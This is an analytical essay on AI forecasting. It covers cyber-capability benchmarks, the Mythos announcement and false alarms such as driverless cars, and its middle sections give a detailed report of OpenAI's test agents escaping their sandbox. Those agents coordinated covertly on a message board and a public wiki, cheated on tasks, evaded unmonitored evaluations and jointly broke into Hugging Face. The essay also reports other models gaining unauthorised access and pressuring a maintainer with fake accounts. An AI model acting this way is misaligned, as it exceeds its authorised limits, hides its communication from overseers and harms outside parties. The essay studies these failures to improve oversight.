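The leaked draft, which Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store, was by far the most specific warning. It named the model, called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and said that defenders would get access first. Anthropic then confirmed to *Fortune* that it was testing a model with "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity. A regulator who read *Fortune* on 26 March would have known most of what mattered 12 days before the announcement and about three weeks before the IMF meetings. Because the draft was promotional, readers had reason to doubt that the model was "far ahead", but little reason to doubt that a stronger hacking model was coming.

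### Why forecasters set Cybench too low

Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions. The AI Digest's median forecast was that the best score would rise from 35% to 62% during 2025, but the best score reached 82%.

The forecasters' miss looks larger in odds than in percentage points. They expected the success rate to rise from 35% to 62%, which would have tripled the odds of solving a task, from about 0.54 to 1.63. It rose to 82%, which multiplied the odds by 8.5. The forecasters therefore expected the odds to double 1.6 times, but they doubled 3.1 times, so by this measure the forecasters foresaw about half the progress.

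Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend and just said the test seemed hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, since these would suggest their models were dangerous and attract scrutiny.

The second argument was reasonable, but forecasters overlooked companies' reasons to publish. A high score impresses customers who want to secure their own software, and a company that warns about its own model can look responsible. The forecasters did better on a related question, giving a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber risk rating from low to medium in 2025, which it did.

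By the end of the year, Cybench results were good evidence that AI hacking was improving fast. But the benchmark was close to saturation, with only about seven tasks left to solve, so it could not help much in predicting how large the next step would be.

### Eight months or 4.7?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure progress with a time horizon like METR's, but for self-contained hacking tasks. At an 80% success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covered easier tests, and found that AI could complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates that report to 18 December.

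The eight-month doubling time was already too long when the next models arrived. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) privately revised it to 4.7 months, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. AISI published this figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. Slightly earlier, IAPS had cited a rounded version, a UK government estimate of four months, in a paper written after the Mythos announcement.

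If the horizon starts at h and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h × 2^(t/d)

The table applies this to Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 1 hour 34 minutes | About 9 hours |

A government planning two years ahead would prepare for very different attackers under these two estimates, but the difference over a few months is much smaller. From December to April, the horizon would grow 1.4-fold at the slower rate and 1.8-fold at the faster one. Publishing the new figure in February would therefore have helped with longer plans but done little to prepare anyone for Mythos in April. Outsiders could also have suspected the faster rate from METR's results on software tasks. AISI calculates that METR's 80%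 horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, even excluding Mythos.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI can't measure the margin precisely because its test was too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Most of the expert times are also estimates. AISI found that the faster trend didn't depend on any single earlier model. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

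### Seven months ahead, at one of the two skills

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the jump. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well AI develops exploits, into one index. It then drew a straight line through the results since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

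Seven months at AISI's faster rate is one and a half doublings, which would make the tasks 2.8 times as long. This is only a rough illustration, because the two organisations use different tests. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the line, so part of Mythos's lead may come from a general speed-up rather than anything particular to Anthropic.

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, because no test both measured this skill alone and could still distinguish the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had reported. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just given these companies and others up to $100 million of free use, so they were searching much harder. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

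### Was it hype?

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model, Mythos, sound powerful. A technology insider told the Washington Examiner (*Security expert*) that the company's warnings were hype meant to help it corner the market. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He didn't think it was one, as long as everyone used AI to improve their security.

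Some sceptics had technical evidence. Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, in curl, a very widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on many tests, and that its launch had not caused a disaster.

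Epoch AI accepted much of this. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage there was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This can save a lot of work, because people have to check every report. Epoch sided with Anthropic on exploits. Many comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

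In AISI's tests, the later version of Mythos, which Anthropic gave its partners, did better than the early one. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a small company network, while the early version and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3. Ten attempts each are too few to rely on by themselves, but the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Neither network had active defences, so the results don't show how well Mythos would do against a defended network such as a bank's.

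Neither of the sceptics' examples settles the argument about finding flaws. Several AI tools had already searched curl before Mythos did, so there may have been little left to find. As for AISLE, recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than searching a large program without knowing where to look. Still, these results show that the ability to find flaws was less new than the headlines suggested, so defenders could have started using AI to find them well before April.

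### How much warning there was

By February 2026, it was clear what kind of event to expect. AI had found hundreds of flaws in real software, state-backed hackers had used it in attacks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their latest models brought new risks. Officials who still believed in the plateau had missed a year of evidence, most of which companies and governments had published in plain English.

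The timing was harder to predict. Epoch AI's trend puts the arrival of a model as good as Mythos at developing exploits around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Nobody could have made exactly this forecast in March, because Epoch AI built the index later and some of its tests were new. But a careful reader of the public evidence could have expected such a model within a year or so, and from 26 March, within weeks.

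Past scores did not foreshadow the size of the jump in exploit development. The leaked draft did, but only in general terms, and it came from a company with a commercial interest in the claim. The number of flaws that companies reported rose partly because of funding that Anthropic announced on the same day as the model, and outsiders could not have anticipated that funding.

Officials could have prepared without knowing when AI hacking ability would jump. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations that run industrial equipment installed security updates at least once a month. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, points out in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* (2026) that water systems and power distribution often depend on local agencies with too little money to modernise. These weaknesses were well known and ordinary hackers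 could already exploit them, so fixing them would have been worthwhile even if Mythos had arrived a year later. That makes the cuts at CISA harder to defend than the failure to predict the model.

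## What warnings preceded the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had put them in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Some of the agents communicated without permission, left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, although its staff had seen similar behaviour since late May.

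In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must develop a working exploit for a program with a known flaw. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

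### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents using the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the test continued | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security staff |
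| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Everyone |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

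The late-May observation could have been the most useful warning because OpenAI was still training the research model, and acting on it then might have improved the model's later behavior. Agents in training sometimes earned rewards for getting around limits or sharing information, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI thinks this probably helped give its agents the idea of setting up a message board during the July tests.

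The decision on 27 June is easier to understand. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack something, so security tools often raise alarms about them, and on-call staff can't stop every test that sets one off. But the staff had also found that agents meant to work alone were passing messages to one another. That was not part of the test, and pausing the test for a day to find out why would have caused little disruption.

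OpenAI's staff responded to the damage on 5 July by shutting down the affected service, blocking the flaws they knew about and reporting one to the software's maker. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. But it had closed only the routes the agents had already used, and the agents found others within about a day of the tests resuming. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

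OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had traced the June alert to the same message board only a week before the outage, so their own leaders should have heard about it even if the team that saw it in May had told no one else.

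OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face recognised them.

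### What executives had heard

Months before the breach, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The *Times* reporters saw the messages, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. We don't know how many other security complaints the executives received, but this one was about the weakness that later let the agents work unnoticed for days.

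OpenAI had also seen another model escape its test environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with the internal model that disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture in May. During a different test, OpenAI told this model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the test's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment to post them there. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows an agent's whole session instead of checking each action separately. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account on 20 July.

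OpenAI had recognised the problem and built a partial remedy by the time of the breach. But the employee who spoke to Booth said models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure hacking ability. That is a good reason not to block hacking during a test, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely, since monitoring an agent doesn't lower its score.

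Existing tools could have helped. After the breach, OpenAI ran records of some of the agents' work through the automatic reviewer it offers to customers. These preliminary tests indicated that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

### What was public before July

Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat by reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known example that OpenAI published about ten years ago, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

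There had also been public reports of models leaving their test environments. According to the news digest *OpenAI o1 Sandbox Escape Confirmed*, the first was in OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1-preview, the safety document released with its first reasoning model. Anthropic disclosed a closer precedent in April 2026. Booth reports that a copy of Mythos used inside the company had gained access it wasn't supposed to have, and that Anthropic found out when the model emailed one of its researchers.

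OpenAI's own agents also left public evidence, but nobody outside the company recognised it. From 24 May, agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, to share advice on cheating at their tasks. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam on 2 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and the activity stopped on 22 June apart from a last burst in early July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Independent researchers found the edits in late August, and Reuters first reported the story. Fortune (2026) later reported that researchers had found signs of similar activity on several more websites.

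The wiki was a public signal, because any outsider could have read it before July, but it would be unfair to blame outsiders for missing it. The moderator had no reason to think that the strange edits came from agents in a test, and few other people had any reason to visit the site. OpenAI was much better placed to notice. The researchers found that the edits stopped soon after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and concluded that its employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the agents. It told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. That may be true of the particular agents, but both cases showed that agents could set up a way to communicate that nobody had given them.

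Several similar accounts came out only after the breach, so they couldn't have warned the public. The security company XBOW and the UK's AISI published theirs within a day of OpenAI's announcement, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. Two more security companies, Horizon3.ai and Armadin, gave theirs to reporters in August.

| Account | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
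| o1-preview leaves its test environment | 2024 | 2024 |
| Mythos gains unauthorised access and emails a researcher | By April 2026 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki | May–July 2026 | Visible at once, recognised in late August |
| OpenAI's mathematics model posts on GitHub | Before July 2026 | Post visible at once, explained on 20 July |
| AISI finds that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat | Not stated | 21 July 2026 |
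| XBOW's agent breaks into a system during a lab test | About December 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
| Horizon3.ai's agent gets beyond its home network | 2019 | August 2026 |
| Armadin's agent tries to break out of an exercise | Not stated | August 2026 |

### Was there anything new about it?

People who build hacking agents disputed OpenAI's description of the incident as "unprecedented". Snehal Antani, who runs Horizon3.ai, said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. Evan Peña of Armadin described an agent that tried to break out of its exercise because it had worked out that the answer might be on the machine outside. His company had to learn to give its agents explicit limits.

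I think the practitioners are right that an agent rewarded for reaching a goal may try any route it can find, and their examples show much weaker systems doing this. Their accounts also make OpenAI's lack of preparation look worse, since companies with far fewer resources had learned to expect this behaviour. But each of their stories is about one agent, and none involves anything like a coordinated attack on another company. The practitioners also have a commercial interest in showing that they understand agents better than the big AI companies do.

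OpenAI could have guarded against the breach without predicting it exactly. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has audited nuclear plants, told Booth that such isolated environments, or sandboxes, are "notoriously insecure". She did not consider OpenAI's environment properly sealed because its agents could connect to a service for downloading software. OpenAI could have physically disconnected its most dangerous tests from the internet, as nuclear plants often do with critical systems, although this would have made the tests slower and less convenient.

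OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Axios' account is more accurate, because OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its internal services, and the tests resumed two days later. The late-May observation, however, may look clearer in hindsight than it was at the time.

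### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of three outside researchers who investigated the breach. She knew the research on reward hacking well, but she wrote afterwards that her first idea of what had happened was badly wrong. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several others, and she thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a garbled description of something ordinary.

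*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had joined a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These numbers cover only part of what happened, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mostly at 7–13 July.

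The agents' cooperation also surprised Cotra. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others useful information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, even though they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong and outside their task.

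Cooperation among agents makes a small risk much larger. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of their test environment. If they work separately, one gets out on average. If they share what they find, all of them can get out once one finds a way, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The expected number that could get out rises from 1 to about 630.

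AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its runs on hacking tests. At that rate, 10,000 runs would include about 1,260 attempts, so a forecaster with this data could have expected a lot of cheating in tests as large as OpenAI's. But the data covered only individual cheating, so it would have given the forecaster no reason to expect hundreds of agents to cheat together.

The agents were also more persistent than their situation justified. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of them may be impossible. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had the data to identify these tasks beforehand, and removing them or letting agents give up might have prevented much of the trouble.

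Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks. Cotra had expected to find them stealing answers from Hugging Face, but most of those that attacked it were looking for information about how the test would score them. They assumed that the test would also check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

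### Other companies' agents

Other AI companies also lost control of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. The models gave too little weight to evidence that the systems were real. Axios reported that Meta had disclosed a similar case, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

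In July, just after AISI published its data on cheating, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had left the model's internet access on and its hacking safeguards off. When AISI replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common.

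When METR called for better investigations after the Hugging Face breach, it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers disobeyed their users, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Much of the industry was therefore giving capable hacking agents difficult goals in environments that were easier to leave than developers thought. Only OpenAI is known to have had hundreds of agents attack another company together, and it was also the one that had trained its research model to be persistent and to collaborate.

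### What people inside and outside OpenAI could have foreseen

By the spring of 2026, outsiders could have expected an agent to break into a real system during a test. They knew that models cheated and sometimes left their test environments, and Mythos had shown that models could exploit flaws in widely used software. But most people who worried about AI hacking had imagined a criminal or a government directing it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, and assumed that someone had got around a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model.

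Outsiders had no useful evidence about the timing, because the only traces from May and June were on websites that almost nobody was reading. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had good reason to expect that agents would get out again if the tests resumed, but they could not have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face or the date 11 July. In May, an agent in training had used someone else's exposed credentials to look for a file on Hugging Face, though OpenAI may have discovered this only when it investigated the breach.

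The number of agents involved was the hardest part to foresee. Most publicly documented reward hacks had involved single agents taking shortcuts, and even Cotra did not guess that more than a thousand agents had worked together. OpenAI had some evidence that its agents would cooperate, since they had been passing messages for two months. Its staff could not have predicted from this that 1,200 would take part, but they knew how many agents they were about to start.

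## How often did similar signals prove false?

Public evidence preceded almost every surprise described so far, but that doesn't make such evidence a good guide to the future. After a surprise such as AlphaGo or the Hugging Face breach, people look back for signs of it, but hardly anyone studies the promising results that led nowhere.

Suppose that, of 100 periods in the history of AI, 10 contain a real jump in ability and 90 don't. One type of signal, such as a striking result from a small research team, comes before 8 of the 10 jumps. In a review that covers only the jumps, the signal appears in 80% of cases and may seem reliable. But it also appears in 20 of the 90 periods without a jump. A jump therefore follows only 8 of the signal's 28 appearances, so the chance of a jump after the signal is about 29%.

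The likelihood ratio measures how informative the signal is. It divides the signal's frequency before jumps by its frequency when there is no jump:

(8/10) ÷ (20/90) = 3.6

Seeing the signal multiplies the odds of a jump by 3.6, from 10:90 to 36:90, which again gives a probability of 29%. The signal is useful, since the chance of a jump without it is only 2 in 72, or about 3%. But a forecaster who saw it and still bet against a jump would be right 71% of the time.

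| Periods without a jump in which the signal appears | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a jump after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 90 | 36 | 80% |
| 20 of 90 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 72 of 90 | 1 | 10%, the same as without looking |

The signal comes before 8 of the 10 jumps in every row, so we need to look at the false alarms, not just the jumps, to tell which row is true.

### Driverless cars by 2020

The best-known false alarm in AI is the driverless car. The table lists predictions reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016), *Exec* (Krisher, 2016), *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?* (Piper, 2020), and Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*.

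| Who | When | Prediction | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 2015 | Readers would be permanent backseat drivers | 2020 | Piper |
| Wang Jin of Baidu | 2015 | Baidu would sell driverless cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Gizmodo |
| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Piper |
| Ford | August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, at first for ride-hailing | 2021 | Durbin |
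| John Zimmer of Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Krisher |

The predictions had some evidence behind them. Lyft and General Motors were testing self-driving cars in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Uber was starting to carry passengers in Pittsburgh with a human backup driver. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists 20 such predictions that executives had made by 2017. He reports that 18 had fallen due and none had come true, even late.

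Driverless taxis do exist in late 2026, but on a much smaller scale than predicted. Google's sister company Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week early in the year, twice as many as in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. FutureSearch puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,500 vehicles in 15 cities in November, or one for every 2,200 cars predicted for 2020 in Business Insider's headline. Waymo has also had to pause freeway trips while it updated its software and suspend its Atlanta service after flash floods, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

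One sceptic got the details right in 2016. Timothy Carone, a professor at Notre Dame, told Krisher that the technology was at least a decade away and that remote operators would help cars out of difficult situations. Waymo's cars do send requests for help to people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that some blocked intersections while waiting.

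Brooks was too sceptical about one thing, driverless taxis. In January 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo offered something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years early. He doesn't fully count it because people help the cars remotely, but most passengers would probably say that nobody was driving.

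The executives' record also weakens the case for taking company insiders more seriously, which AlphaGo and the Millennium problems seemed to support. Demis Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem is memorable because it came nearly true, while Brooks's list contains 18 insiders who were wrong. That list isn't a fair sample either, since Brooks uses it to show how strong the hype was. A better rule may be that insiders know more than outsiders about the next few months, when they can already see the product working in the lab. DeepMind had a finished program and a match date, while Ford was promising a car five years ahead.

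### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added, "It might be 10 years".

Ten years later, the US has about 10% more radiologists and still doesn't have enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

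His defence is partly fair. Mousa points out in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia better than a panel of radiologists as early as 2017. Knowable Magazine reports that some current tools read images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that US regulators had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. But the advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would need fewer of them, and that assumption was wrong.

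Despite better scores, AI did not replace radiologists, partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks and partly because US public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Cheaper and faster imaging also increased demand, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

A person can also catch things that a more accurate machine misses. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of nodules. Their misses probably overlap more than that, and using both creates more false alarms to check, but a hospital could still find more nodules by keeping the radiologist.

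A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of this kind of false alarm.

### AI that writes the code

Some early predictions about programming were wrong by much less. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. Neither had happened across programming as a whole by those deadlines. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but there is no agreed measure of its share elsewhere.

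Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, which makes the forecast hard to score. Multiplying his timeline by Todd's factor of one to three for company leaders' forecasts would have put the 90% milestone between June 2025 and September 2026. That range looks about right for AI companies and too early for everyone else. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years covers the period to about 2030. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has since argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

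### Did early forecasters expect too much?

Collections of forecasts are a better test than famous quotations, because people choose the questions before they know the answers. Prieto summarises three early analyses of AI questions on Metaculus. The first, from July 2021, covered 64 resolved questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress.

The evidence came mostly from 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If those forecasts were right and the outcomes were independent, which they probably weren't, there was only a 2.5% chance that so few would happen. With forecasts from the more cautious end of the crowd, the chance was 25%. On 16 questions about quantities, half the outcomes suggested faster progress than forecast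 and half slower. Only two fell inside the range that forecasters gave a 50% chance of containing the answer, so they were overconfident about these quantities.

Two analyses from 2023 measured accuracy instead of bias. In the more comprehensive one, which covered 152 questions, the forecasts were clearly better than chance but less accurate than Metaculus's average on other subjects.

Prieto's own study found no overall bias, but when a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to be below the forecasters' 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, it would be four times as likely to fall in the second range. So when an expected advance didn't arrive, the outcome often fell far short of the forecast. But most of these questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so they provide little evidence about false alarms since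 then.

### Slowdowns that didn't come

Signs that progress is ending can also be false alarms. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many people had expected a leap and took the modest improvement they saw as evidence of a plateau. But OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon should grow only about 1.4-fold in that period, so a model exactly on trend would have felt like a small step. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours. Fifteen months later, its figure for the best model was about 40 hours.

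On 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani made a more careful case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted METR's results for 15 leading models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025.

This curve is a sigmoid, which reaches half its final height at the inflection point. If the horizon was at most two and a quarter hours in June 2025, it could therefore never exceed about four and a half. Within a month, Cotra was discussing a model with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its uncertainty range, 5 hours, was above that limit.

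Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason step by step. It allows a new technology to keep overall growth going while an older one levels off. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattened.

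The horizon hadn't flattened by November. If it had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached about 10 hours, and METR reported roughly four times that. METR's longer tasks make the comparison rough, but a plateau would have put the horizon below 10 hours.

The paper's single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues had chosen it to minimise exactly that error, which depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal proportional errors the same weight at every length. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair and said they were offering a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential and that 15 models can't show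 where it will bend, so readers should have doubted the plateau as much as the exponential.

### Do social effects lag behind ability?

Radiology and driverless cars suggest that a prediction can be nearly right about what AI can do and badly wrong about what it will change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument more generally in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish invention, the development of new AI methods such as large language models, from innovation, the development of products that use them. Adoption follows when people and organisations decide to use those products, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies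 too, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

Brooks had based his 2018 predictions on a similar distinction between the speeds of research, hype, deployment and economic change. Epoch AI also points out that forecasters who think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to come late.

AI has had no visible effect on total employment or output so far, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that its effects will take decades. Revenue growth is harder to reconcile with that view. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly rate reached $105 billion in August 2026, more than triple its level at the start of the year, and customers wouldn't pay that much for products they hadn't adopted in some form. That growth is compatible with small aggregate effects for now, since $105 billion is only about a third of 1%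 of US output. Three more years of tripling would bring revenue to $2.8 trillion, nearly a tenth of today's output, which would be hard to reconcile with a timeline of decades. If growth slows sharply before then, their account will look much better. Revenue measures what customers spend on AI, which may be more or less than what they gain from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best where institutions have to approve a technology and someone is liable for its mistakes, and they themselves treat highly consequential tasks separately from others. But a computer-checked proof settles a conjecture without any company adopting it, and a criminal can use a new hacking tool the day it appears. So a false alarm about radiologists' jobs is weak evidence against a warning about hacking.

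### Why the false alarms can't be counted

No likelihood ratio is available for real AI signals because nobody has a complete list of false alarms. Newspapers repeat Hinton's remark because he is famous, but thousands of less famous people must have made predictions that nobody checked. Executives have retracted some of their predictions. Even on Metaculus, questions can stay open long after their deadlines. In one case, up to 40 overdue AI questions were still unresolved 18 months after their author had promised to resolve them.

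Counting signals that were never explicit predictions is harder still. Researchers publish a huge number of striking results, and whether one counts as a false alarm depends on what it was supposed to foreshadow and by when. The driverless cars of 2016 were a false alarm if the deadline was 2020, but they were also an early signal of Waymo's service. Warnings of harm are also hard to count because people may act on them. If a company fixes a flaw after a warning and no attack follows, a simple count will treat the warning as false.

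A usable count of false signals would require choosing a type of evidence, such as a benchmark score doubling within a year, listing every case up to a fixed date, and then recording what followed each one. Forecasting tournaments come closest to this, but they cover only the questions their organisers thought worth asking.

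## Which errors of judgement recur?

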